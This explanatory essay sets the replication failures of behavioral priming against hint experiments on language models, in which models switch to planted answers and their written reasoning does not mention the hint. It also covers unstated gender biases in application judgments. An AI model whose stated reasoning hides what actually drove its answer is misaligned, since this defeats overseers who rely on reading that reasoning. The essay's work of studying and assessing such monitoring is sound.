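# Behavioral Priming's Replication Failures and the Evidence for Hidden Influence on AI Reasoning

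## The two claims and the argument that links them

Behavioral priming, which many psychologists call social priming, is the claim that incidental exposure to a concept changes people's later behavior without their noticing. In the best-known example, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in 1996 that people who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age walked out of the laboratory more slowly than people who had not, as Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) recount in *Behavioral Priming*.

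AI researchers now make a similar claim about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They add a cue to a question, and the model's answer changes, but its written reasoning never mentions the cue. They infer that the cue influenced the model in a way that a reader of the reasoning could not have seen. This matters because developers hope to supervise AI systems partly by reading that reasoning. Young (2026) warns in *Lie to Me* that such monitoring gives a false sense of security if unmentioned factors can change the answer.

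Most behavioral priming findings failed when independent teams repeated the experiments. Whether the newer findings about hidden influence on AI reasoning could fail the same way depends on exactly what researchers claim and how they test it.

Neither claim concerns semantic priming, a different effect with a similar name. People recognize "nurse" as a word faster when they have just read "doctor" than when they have just read something unrelated. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* that psychologists have directly repeated such experiments many times, often with many trials per participant in every condition, so that each person serves as their own comparison. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found the effect in data from 25,163 participants and 19 languages. That study was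 a Registered Report, so the journal accepted its research plan before seeing any results. The doubts about priming concern what people do, choose or strive for after exposure to a concept, not how fast they recognize words.

### Language models, prompts and written reasoning

A language model first receives a prompt, which is a question, perhaps with instructions, documents or an earlier conversation. It then produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually at random in line with those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different text, and sometimes to a different answer, on different runs. Researchers can reduce this variation by having the software always pick the most probable piece.

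A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Many of these models separate the reasoning from the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family among the models whose reasoning outsiders can read.

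Each sentence of a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But much of the computation happens inside the network and never appears as text. Researchers therefore ask how faithful the stated reasoning is, meaning how closely it matches the process that produced the model's answer.

### A hint experiment, step by step

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. A cue is any feature of the input whose influence is under test, and a hint is a cue that points to a particular answer. Young's study follows the usual procedure, with multiple-choice questions that have four options each:

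1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer and the chain of thought. This run is the baseline.
2. Pick one of the three incorrect options at random and ask the question again with a hint that points to it.
3. Compare the two answers. If the second differs from the first and matches the hinted option, count the response as an influenced case.
4. For influenced cases only, have a judge read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model.

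One hint is a statement that a Stanford professor favors the option, and another is a statement that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation. A third is a block of data that looks like a leaked answer key and contains the answer.

This procedure produces two percentages. The follow rate is the share of tested questions on which the model gives a different answer without the hint and switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. The acknowledgment rate, which many papers call the faithfulness rate, is the share of influenced cases in which the judge finds that the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. An influenced case without acknowledgment is "unverbalized".

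Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five of the hints were added as text. They were used in 29,880 runs, and 10,276 of those, about a third, were influenced cases. The main judge, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgment in 7,161 of the influenced cases, or 69.7%. The other 3,115 were unverbalized, which is about 30% of the influenced cases but only about 10% of all runs with a text hint. Published figures normally use the number of influenced cases as the denominator, and a reader who misses this will overestimate how often unverbalized influence occurred.

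Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence. In an early test with the professor hint, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested thirty models, including newer ones, and found that all of them followed incorrect hints at least some of the time.

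### Three claims inside one

The statement that a cue had a hidden influence on a model's reasoning contains three separate claims:

1. Change: the cue changed the answer.
2. Omission: the chain of thought did not acknowledge the cue.
3. Covert steering: the cue therefore steered the model's reasoning without showing itself in the text.

An invented example shows how one claim can be true without the other. A model has to choose among four diagnoses for a patient with a persistent cough. It answers C, asthma, when the prompt contains no hint, but switches to B, acid reflux, when the prompt includes the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B."

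Suppose the chain of thought compares the two diagnoses, describes them as close, and cites the professor's opinion as the deciding factor. The hint changed the answer, and readers can see this in the reasoning, so the claim of change is true but the claim of omission is false.

Suppose the chain of thought never mentions the professor and is identical to what the model wrote without the hint. It favors asthma, but the final answer is reflux. The answer has changed and the chain of thought omits the hint, but the hint affected only the final choice, not the written reasoning. Covert steering would require the hint to affect that reasoning too. For example, the chain of thought might dwell on every symptom of reflux, ignore the patient's wheezing, and conclude reflux through what looks like ordinary medical argument.

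The answer can also change without the hint causing it. A model that rates the two diagnoses as almost equally likely may answer asthma on one run and reflux on the next, even without a hint. Comparing one run with the hint to one without it could therefore show an apparent influence by chance. The chain of thought wouldn't mention the professor in that case because the professor didn't affect the answer.

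The procedure measures, imperfectly, whether a hint changes the answer and whether the written reasoning omits it. Covert steering is inferred from those measurements. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute this inference in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a chain of thought has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a large network into a line of sentences, and that an incomplete account can still be accurate in what it includes. They also found that unmentioned hints influenced answers both directly and through the written reasoning, in proportions that varied with the model, the task and the hint.

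Where the influence does run through the reasoning, it may be mild at each step. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of a sentence supporting the hinted answer that might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. Many such nudges over a long chain of thought can lead the model to the hinted answer. On this account, the model doesn't mention the hint because doing so seldom helps solve the problem, and it need not be trying to conceal anything. "Covert" can then mean only that the influence is not visible in the text. Showing that a model hides its reasons on purpose would require a different kind of experiment.

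Doyen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Nisbett and Wilson, note that a person can be unaware of a stimulus, unaware of their own response, or unaware that the stimulus influenced the response. They found it unclear which kind of unawareness the participants in the old-age study had reported. A chain of thought is similarly ambiguous when it mentions the professor's opinion without saying that the opinion decided the answer, and researchers disagree about whether to count such a mention as acknowledgment.

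### Four statistical terms

The case against behavioral priming is largely statistical, and its terms are easy to misunderstand. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found persistent misunderstandings even among people with advanced statistical training.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. Psychologists often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If walking times have a standard deviation of one second and primed people take half a second longer on average, d is 0.5. Most studies of language models use percentage points instead. If a hint raises the share of runs ending in answer B from 10% to 30%, its effect is 20 points.

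A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Suppose a coin lands on the same side nine times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about 2% of the time, so p is about 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a p-value of 0.05 or less statistically significant. This does not mean the coin has a 2% chance of being fair. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the assumptions also cover how the analysis was conducted, including that nobody selected the result for its small p-value. Someone who tosses a fair coin in fifty sets of ten will get, on average, about one set this lopsided. If they report only that set, its p-value of 0.02 is not evidence that the coin is unfair.

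A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time, if the method's assumptions hold. Harris and colleagues repeated an experiment in which words such as "strive" and "succeed" had improved people's scores on word puzzles. With 98 students, they found an effect size (d) of −0.24, meaning that the primed students did slightly worse, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.15. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. They are also consistent with a small benefit, but a benefit of 0.5 fits them poorly.

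Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two studies with 80% power each. Even if the effect is real, the chance that both detect it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance that only one does is 32%. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a finding. Repeated failures are much stronger evidence, because five studies with 80% power each would all miss a real effect only about once in 3,000 attempts.

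### The argument from analogy

The argument that carries doubt from priming to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

- Findings of behavioral priming failed because of particular weaknesses in the research behind them.
- Hint studies share those weaknesses.
- So the findings of hint studies deserve similar doubt.

The premise about priming has a good deal of support. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* reports dozens of failures to confirm earlier findings and says many researchers now regard the field as a lesson in shaky statistical methods. Harris and colleagues describe one way this could have happened. If many teams run small, low-powered experiments and journals publish only the significant results, the literature fills with large effects that are false positives. Critics also say that experimenters could have known which participants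 had seen the prime, and that measures of awareness were loose. They also point to "forking paths", the many defensible choices researchers can make about design and analysis. Making those choices after seeing the data makes chance findings likely.

These weaknesses explain how effects that were absent, or much smaller than reported, could look well established, but they do not show that any given effect is absent. The analogy can therefore show at most that published hint studies are poor evidence for hidden influence, which might still be common.

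The premise that hint studies share the weaknesses is harder to judge as a whole, because one study can have some of the weaknesses and not others. Young did not preregister the work, so no dated public record fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The baseline was a single run per question, and a second judging method raised the overall acknowledgment rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. But the study comprised 41,832 runs, and Young released the prompts, outputs and judgments for others to check. The weaknesses also affect different parts of the claim. An unstable baseline weakens the evidence that the hint changed the answer, and an unreliable judge weakens the evidence that the model omitted any mention of the hint. Covert steering could remain unproven even if the baseline and the judge were perfect.

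It also matters which kind of priming hint studies are compared with. Their claim of a hidden influence on a decision resembles the claim of behavioral priming, but their design is closer to that of semantic priming, since researchers ask the same question with and without the cue and compare the results over many trials. Someone who gave more weight to design than to subject matter could start from semantic priming, which has held up in replication.

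Researchers can run a model thousands of times on one question without any run affecting the next, whereas a person who has read the old-age words cannot return to the state before reading them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. This let them estimate how much the hint changed the probability of an answer. A single pair of runs would show only whether the answer happened to change. However, repeated runs of one model on one question don't show whether the result holds for other models or questions.

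Researchers also control the entire input, so the hinted and unhinted prompts can differ by a single sentence. Doyen and colleagues suspected that experimenters in the old-age study had passed their expectations on to the participants, which cannot happen when the prompt is fixed text and no experimenter is present. Researchers still choose the wording, however. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the earlier study they were modeled on, and Young suspects that this raised both the follow rate and the acknowledgment rate.

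Finally, researchers can inspect an open-weight model's internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a method that translates intermediate calculations into their most likely words, on chains of thought that contained no hint words such as "professor". Those words still appeared inside the network, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. They treat this as a coarse view, because a word can be present inside the network without affecting the answer. Outsiders can see much less of closed models. For many of the newest ones, Redwood Research had to judge a summary of the reasoning in its replication, because the companies do not release the original text.

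## How the evidence for behavioral priming failed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported the old-age effect in 1996 as one of three demonstrations that activating a concept can set off behavior. The participants were students at New York University. In one of the other two experiments, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "rude" and "bother" interrupted a conversation sooner than students who had unscrambled neutral or polite ones. In the other, a computer flashed photographs of Black or white men's faces too briefly for students to notice them. Students shown Black faces reacted with more hostility when the computer seemed to have lost their work.

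The walking experiment became the best known. Each of 30 students received 30 sets of five words and had to make a four-word sentence from each set. Half the students got sets containing words such as "Florida," "bingo" and "wrinkle," and the other half got neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean." The researchers left out every word about slowness so that any slower walking would have to come from the stereotype of old people.

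When a student finished, the experimenter pointed out the elevator down the hall. An assistant, who appeared to be waiting for a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk over the first 9.75 meters of the corridor. Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same times, 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

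Both differences were statistically significant. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 analysis by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports an effect size d of 1.04 in the first study and 0.79 in the second. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but groups of 15 people are too small to detect even a large effect reliably.

The researchers did not measure the steps they proposed between the words and the walking, though their two significant results from one procedure looked like strong evidence. In their account, the words activated the stereotype of old people, which activated the idea of slowness, which slowed the walking. They never checked whether their students associated old age with walking slowly. They did test one alternative explanation, that the old-age words made students sad, and found no sign of it in 33 other students.

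### Failed repetitions that appeared as new findings

The first sign that the effect might not replicate came two years later. In two of the studies in *Seeing one thing and doing another* (1998), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues timed people walking after they had worked with either old-age words or neutral ones. The old-age group walked slightly more slowly, with effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.29, but neither difference was statistically significant.

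The researchers presented these studies as evidence of a moderator, a condition that changes the size of an effect or determines whether it occurs. Participants who had also judged a particular old person, Princess Juliana of the Netherlands, walked faster than everyone else. This difference was significant and became the main reported result. Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that people compare themselves with a specific example and shift their behavior away from it. They suggested that the basic effect was missing because a judgment task between the words and the walk had mostly removed it. If so, an innocuous task had removed most of a supposedly large effect.

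To claim a moderator, researchers need a significant interaction, which means that the effect differs between two conditions by more than chance would readily produce. They can find one even when the basic comparison between primed and unprimed people shows nothing. Schimmack found the same pattern in later work on old-age priming, and Replication Index gives these effect sizes for the basic comparison:

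| Year | Researchers | Old-age prime against control (d) | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bargh and colleagues | 1.04 and 0.79 | Old-age words slow walking |
| 1998 | Dijksterhuis and colleagues | 0.25 and 0.29 | Judging one particular old person speeds walking |
| 2002 | Hull and colleagues | 0.57 and 0.54 | The prime affects only highly self-conscious people |
| 2006 | Cesario and colleagues | 0.23 | Words about youth speed people up |
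| 2008 | Jefferis and Fazio | −0.05 | The effect depends on a stopping rule in a word puzzle |
| 2011 | Wyer | 0.70 | Old-age words slow walking and impair working memory |

None of the six results from 1998 to 2008 was significant, but Bargh later cited several of these studies as support for the original finding. Some of the moderators may be real, but researchers who look for a moderator after a disappointing main result can usually try several, a problem known as forking paths.

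### Infrared timing and experimenters' expectations

In Brussels, Doyen and colleagues ran the best-known replication. They worried that a person with a stopwatch might let expectations affect the timing, and that the experimenter who handed out the word task might have treated primed students differently. The 1996 article describes a precaution against the second problem, although Doyen and colleagues wrote that it did not. The experimenter packaged the tasks in advance and picked packets at random to avoid knowing which version a student had. However, Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the materials was enough to reveal the version.

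Their first experiment had 120 participants, twice as many as the two 1996 studies combined. Two hidden infrared sensors timed the walk, and participants took the word task from a sealed envelope so that the experimenter wouldn't see which version it was. The primed group took 6.27 seconds and the unprimed group 6.39. The difference was far from significant and in the opposite direction from the prediction that priming would slow people down.

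In a second experiment, with 50 participants, the team manipulated the expectations of ten experimenters. They told five that primed people would walk more slowly and the other five that primed people would walk faster. They also made sure each experimenter knew who had received the old-age words. To make the briefing convincing, they had an actor pose as each experimenter's first participant and behave as predicted. The experimenters timed the walks with a stopwatch, while the infrared sensors recorded the true times.

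| What the experimenter expected | Timing method | Primed (seconds) | Unprimed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The experimenters' expectations therefore affected the results in two ways. When experimenters expected slowness, primed participants did walk more slowly, presumably because they picked up cues from the experimenter's manner. When experimenters expected speed, primed participants walked no faster, but their stopwatch times were faster, so a study with only a stopwatch would have reported an effect that did not exist.

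Doyen and colleagues argued that the prime and the experimenters' expectations had worked together, because primed participants slowed down for one group of experimenters but did not speed up for the other. That interpretation rests on about 25 participants and five experimenters per expectation, so it has the same small-sample problem as the original study. The experiment shows that expectations can produce a result like the one from 1996, but not that they did so in 1996.

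FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 1996 study, this one and an earlier one by Harold Pashler and colleagues, and classifies both as failures.

### Kahneman's letter

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. On September 26, 2012, he emailed a group of priming researchers. *Kahneman’s Open Letter to Priming Researchers* reproduces the email in full. Failed replications and the exposure of fraudulent researchers had already damaged the field's reputation. Kahneman called the field "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research," as quoted in National Geographic's *Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman calls for ‘daisy chain’ of psychology replications* (2012). He still described himself as a "general believer"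 but warned that he saw "a train wreck looming," according to Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017).

Kahneman proposed a "daisy chain" in which each laboratory would openly check its neighbor's results. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz, who defended priming, responded in Scientific American's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* (2012). He thought "a few persistent priming skeptics" were drowning out the expert consensus, but he was willing to join if the exercise did not single out one area of research.

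The priming laboratories never set up the chain of replications Kahneman had proposed. In 2017, according to Replication Index, he cited a 1969 argument about underpowered research. Low-powered studies miss most true effects but produce false positives at the usual rate, so a larger share of their significant results is false. Kahneman admitted that he had trusted the published priming studies too much when writing *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

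### Seventy close replications

Kahneman's chain would have shown whether laboratories could reproduce one another's findings. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* is the nearest substitute. For it, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) gathered every close replication of a priming study that they could find. A close replication keeps the original materials, measures and procedure as nearly as possible. The review included effects on thoughts and attitudes as well as behavior, but left out studies that tested only whether a concept came to mind more easily, as ordinary semantic priming studies do.

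They found 70 replications of 49 different findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The average effect size fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications, and the effect was smaller than the original in 66 of the 70 replications. Only 12 replications, or 17%, produced a significant effect in the original direction.

All 12 came from teams that included an author of the original study:

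| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.02 to 0.03) |

The independent results were also consistent with there being no effects. Their p-values were spread about evenly between zero and one, whereas small but real effects would have produced more low p-values than high ones. The effect sizes varied from study to study no more than expected by chance.

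Original researchers may succeed more often because they know practical details that outsiders miss. They may also have more to lose from a failure, which would make them more likely to leave one unpublished or to analyze the data until they get a positive result. The data fit the second explanation better. A real effect should be easier to detect in a large sample, but the successful replications had a median of 60 participants and the unsuccessful ones had 132. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. These figures don't show how much authorship, sample size and preregistration each matter, because the three probably overlap. Teams with an original author may also have run smaller studies and preregistered fewer of them.

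For their review, Mac Giolla and colleagues searched only one database and the program of one conference, and they had to drop many articles during data extraction, some because they did not report enough statistics. They also excluded studies that compared each participant with themselves under different conditions. The record of failure therefore comes from experiments that compared separate groups of people, which hint studies do not do.

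### A meta-analysis that reached the opposite conclusion

A year earlier, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) had pooled 862 effects from 351 studies in *Priming Behavior*. They found an average effect size of 0.37 and concluded that priming is real and robust. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues had found a similar average, 0.33 to 0.35 across 352 effects, in *On Priming Action*, an earlier meta-analysis that shared an author with *Priming Behavior*. They thought publication bias had distorted the average only slightly.

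Publication bias can explain how such an average and the failed replications can both be correct. Suppose 200 teams each test a prime that has no effect, with 30 participants per team. By chance, about five teams will get a significant result in the predicted direction. In a sample that small, only an effect size above about 0.75 is significant, so these five will report effects averaging about 0.9. If journals publish those five studies and ten of the others, whose effects average zero, a meta-analysis of the 15 will correctly find an average of about 0.3 in the published studies, even though the prime has no effect. Independent teams that repeat one of the five studies and publish whatever they find will, on average, get zero.

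Dai and colleagues looked for this bias and found some. Published reports had an average effect of 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26, and small studies tended to find larger effects than big ones. They then estimated what the average would be without the bias. Two of their methods, PET and PEESE, take the trend linking small studies to large effects and extend it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. The others make an assumption about which results researchers and journals hold back. The answers differ a good deal:

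| Method or assumption | Corrected average d |
|---|---|
| Small-study trend, using the standard error (PET) | 0.15 |
| Small-study trend, using the squared standard error (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Severe bias in favor of significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe bias in favor of significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |
| Significant results 10,000 times as likely to appear in print | 0.14 |

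Dai and colleagues preferred the estimate of 0.27 to 0.03 because their collection contains both negative and positive effects. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since some negative results can be published even if journals mostly want confirmations. They also note that the method behind the 0.14 gives a significant effect even when they assume severe bias toward results in the predicted direction. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is perfect, and that each one's performance depends on how often researchers used questionable practices, which nobody knows.

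Preregistered studies offer a more direct check because they leave researchers less freedom to search for a significant result. The 13 preregistered effects in Dai and colleagues' data came from only three reports and averaged 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.24. Dai and colleagues considered this too little evidence to settle the question. The 27 preregistered replications in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review also averaged 0.02, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.17. The two collections may share some studies, but both are hard to reconcile with a typical effect of 0.37.

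The average also depended on what the control group saw. It was 0.32 for neutral words and 0.56 for nonsense words, although only 31 effects came from the nonsense-word studies.

Even an unbiased average of 0.37 would not establish the claim that made priming famous, that cues can change people's behavior without their awareness. In Replication Index's *Priming*, also from August 2026, Schimmack notes that 84% of the effects came from primes that participants could see, and that only 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. A visible reminder of money or religion might change behavior because people notice it and respond. Schimmack also objects that the pooled effects vary so widely that a new study could easily find a negative one. An average over such different primes and outcomes doesn't show which experiments, if any, work reliably.

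### The old-age studies pooled

Schimmack therefore ran a meta-analysis of old-age priming alone. It covers 15 tests from 12 studies in eight articles, all published by 2012, and uses a statistical model to estimate and correct for journals' preference for significant results. Replication Index reports a corrected effect size of 0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.71.

The best estimate is slightly higher than the average in Dai and colleagues' much larger collection, but its interval includes zero, so the evidence doesn't establish an effect or rule one out. The studies disagree so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.10 to 1.03. Doyen's null result in 2012 is consistent with that range, so it conflicted only with the confidence people had placed in the original study. The estimate may still be too high, because several laboratories have mentioned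 failures they never published, and a correction based on so few studies is uncertain.

### The defense of priming and the replies

Defenders of priming expect its effects to depend on context. The word "Florida" can suggest old age only to people who connect the two, and the idea of old age can slow only people who associate it with slowness. Bargh suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. On this view, a failed replication shows the limits of an effect, not that the original finding was wrong. Doyen and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by asking 80 people which words they associated with old age and adapting their materials to the answers.

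Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that context can matter, but reply that it explains their results only if all 52 independent attempts ran into some unknown condition that cancels the effect. This is harder to believe because the independent results vary no more than chance predicts. They should vary more if context made priming work in some laboratories but not in others. Researchers can always propose another hidden condition after a failure, but unless they say in advance where the effect should appear, no result can count against the effect.

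Another defense is that the replications were faulty. Bargh complained that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in all 30 items, which could make participants notice the theme and resist it. But the 1996 article lists 28 such words for its own 30 items. Bargh also said that Doyen's team had drawn attention to walking by telling participants to go straight down the hall. Doyen's team reported only directing them to the end of the corridor, and the 1996 experimenter had likewise told students where the elevator was. Doyen's team later ran another study to meet Bargh's objections, which also failed to replicate the effect.

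A more general version of this defense is that replication takes a skill that outsiders lack. More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Dai and colleagues make the better point that replicators also have choices. They decide which study to repeat and how, and a failure to replicate a famous finding may now be easier to publish than a success. Preregistration limits the choices replicators can make once they have data, but it can't stop them from choosing weak materials at the start. Mac Giolla and colleagues looked for unpublished replications among conference presentations, but only two of the thirty they found met their criteria, which is too few to rule out a bias toward failures.

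Bargh relied most on conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different primes and behaviors. Dozens or even hundreds of these had succeeded, and Bargh argued that one failure could not outweigh them. Varied methods that agree would be better evidence than one experiment repeated many times. However, when a conceptual replication fails, researchers can blame the new method and leave the study unpublished, so the number of published successes means little without the number of attempts. In a 2012 post defending priming, the psychologist Matthew Lieberman argued that the exact primes and walking distances hardly mattered. He also mentioned that his own laboratory had failed to reproduce the old-age effect and had not published the result.

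Dai and colleagues also found a pattern that publication bias alone would not obviously produce. Words that name a behavior, such as "achieve," usually had a positive effect on that behavior, but the effect reversed when experimenters made participants value the behavior less. This could mean that the words activate a goal, which people drop once it loses its appeal. But 89% of the studies didn't manipulate the behavior's value, and comparing different studies can't show that value caused the difference.

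The hardest objection to answer is that the independent teams, which tested 35 of the 49 findings, may have picked ones that already looked doubtful. Other priming effects could be more reliable. Mac Giolla and colleagues concede that their sample was not random and conclude only that the burden of proof has shifted to the defenders, who need at least some successful replications by independent teams. This seems right, since the failures leave little reason to believe any particular published effect that only its discoverers have reproduced.

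### A checklist of weaknesses

Priming research had these separate weaknesses:

1. Small samples: the study has too little power to measure a plausible effect with any precision.
2. Selective publication: successes reach readers more often than failures.
3. Flexible analysis: researchers choose measures, exclusions or comparisons after seeing the data.
4. Experimenter expectations: someone who knows the hypothesis or the condition can affect the behavior or the way it is recorded.
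5. Unstable baseline: the apparent effect depends on which comparison the researchers use.
6. Loose tests of awareness: researchers treat a failure to mention an influence as proof that the person did not notice it.
7. Untested mechanism: researchers observe the cue and the behavior and assume the steps between them.
8. Rescue by moderator: researchers explain a missing effect by a condition that they propose afterward and do not test separately.
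9. No independent close replication: only the original team, or studies with different methods, support the finding.

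## Effect sizes and sample sizes compared

Small samples are the main weakness of priming research. They make studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they do find. Hint studies involve thousands of runs, which may protect them from both problems, depending on how large the effects are and how many of those runs count as separate observations.

### Why small studies exaggerate

With only 15 people in each group, the groups differ a good deal by chance. If researchers repeated such a study many times, their estimates of d would typically miss the true value by about 0.37, which is called the standard error. A result has to be about twice its standard error to reach significance, so d would have to be about 0.75 or more here.

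Suppose the true effect of old-age words on walking is 0.42, the corrected estimate in Replication Index. In a study with 15 people per group, an observed effect must be at least 0.75 to be significant. Over many repetitions, the significant results would average a little under 1, more than twice the true effect. The two 1996 studies reported effects of 1.04 and 0.79.

Such a study would also have only about 20% power, so the chance of two significant results in a row is about 4%. Schimmack concludes that either Bargh was lucky or something particular to the experiment inflated the effect. For example, the word "Florida" might have slowed students in New York by making them think of the laid-back South rather than old age. Detecting an effect of 0.42 with 80% power takes about 90 people per group.

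Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give names to the errors that low power produces. A Type S error, for sign, is a significant result in the wrong direction. A Type M error, for magnitude, is a significant result that misstates the size of the effect. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For estimates that follow a normal distribution, their method gives these values:

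| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 2.0 | about 50% | 1.4 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 | 5% |

Even a sample of thousands can be too small to measure a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin reanalyzed a study of 2,972 people that reported that the most attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of these parents' firstborn children, compared with 48% for other parents, a statistically significant difference of 8 points with a standard error of 3.3. But other research on births suggests that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about a point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of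 being in the wrong direction. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the exaggeration would be 25-fold and the chance of a wrong direction about 40%.

These figures depend on the assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the study. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has since said he would not use this method in practice, although the 2014 article recommended it. The calculation is best treated as a warning about design, since it can't show how far off a particular published estimate is.

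### The model results in percentage points

Three sets of results cover the range of effects that researchers report for language models. The first is Young's follow rates. The second is from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, which measured how often 11 models followed a planted answer without acknowledging it. The third is from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which had models judge pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender. The researchers looked for attributes that changed the models' decisions but seldom appeared in their stated reasons.

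| Source | What the number measures | Models | Percentage points | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Average follow rate over six hints | 12 | 20 to 45 | 498 questions per model |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Unacknowledged following, minus the baseline | 11 | 3 to 38 | 60 questions per model |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Difference in acceptance rates | 7 | 1.5 to 6 (median 3.1) | 766 to 2,500 pairs per attribute |

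The numbers use the same unit but measure different things. A follow rate includes cases in which the model openly credits the hint, and it does not subtract answers that would have changed anyway. Dhoot and colleagues counted only cases in which the model did not acknowledge the hint, and subtracted how often it chose the same option without one. The application study measured a net difference, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

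Converting percentage points to d allows a rough comparison with priming. If a model accepts about half of all applications, the standard deviation of its yes-or-no decisions is 50 points, so a 3-point effect is a d of about 0.06 and a 38-point effect is a d of about 0.76. The average effect in Mac Giolla and colleagues' priming replications, a d of 0.14, would be about 7 points. The conversion changes when acceptance rates are far from 50%, and differences among people are not the same as differences among applications. Still, the hiring and loan biases are clearly no larger than the effects that remained when psychologists repeated the priming experiments. Larger samples and matched pairs make the biases easier to detect.

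### How many pairs a test needs

Studies that give a model two versions of each question or application usually get the same decision for both versions in most pairs. Only the discordant pairs, in which the decisions differ, show which way the cue shifts decisions. McNemar's test checks whether these pairs favor one direction more than would be expected if both directions were equally likely.

Suppose a model evaluates each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It makes the same decision both times for 900 of them, accepts only the woman in 65 pairs, and accepts only the man in 35. Then 10% of the pairs are discordant, and the acceptance rate is 3 percentage points higher for women. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand.

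The number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − E²))² ÷ E²

where D is the share of discordant pairs and E is the effect, both written as proportions. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first square root reflects how much the result would vary by chance if the cue had no effect, and the second how much it would vary if the effect were E. With D at 0.10 and E at 0.03, the top of the fraction is about 0.78 and the bottom is 0.0009, so the test needs about 870 pairs.

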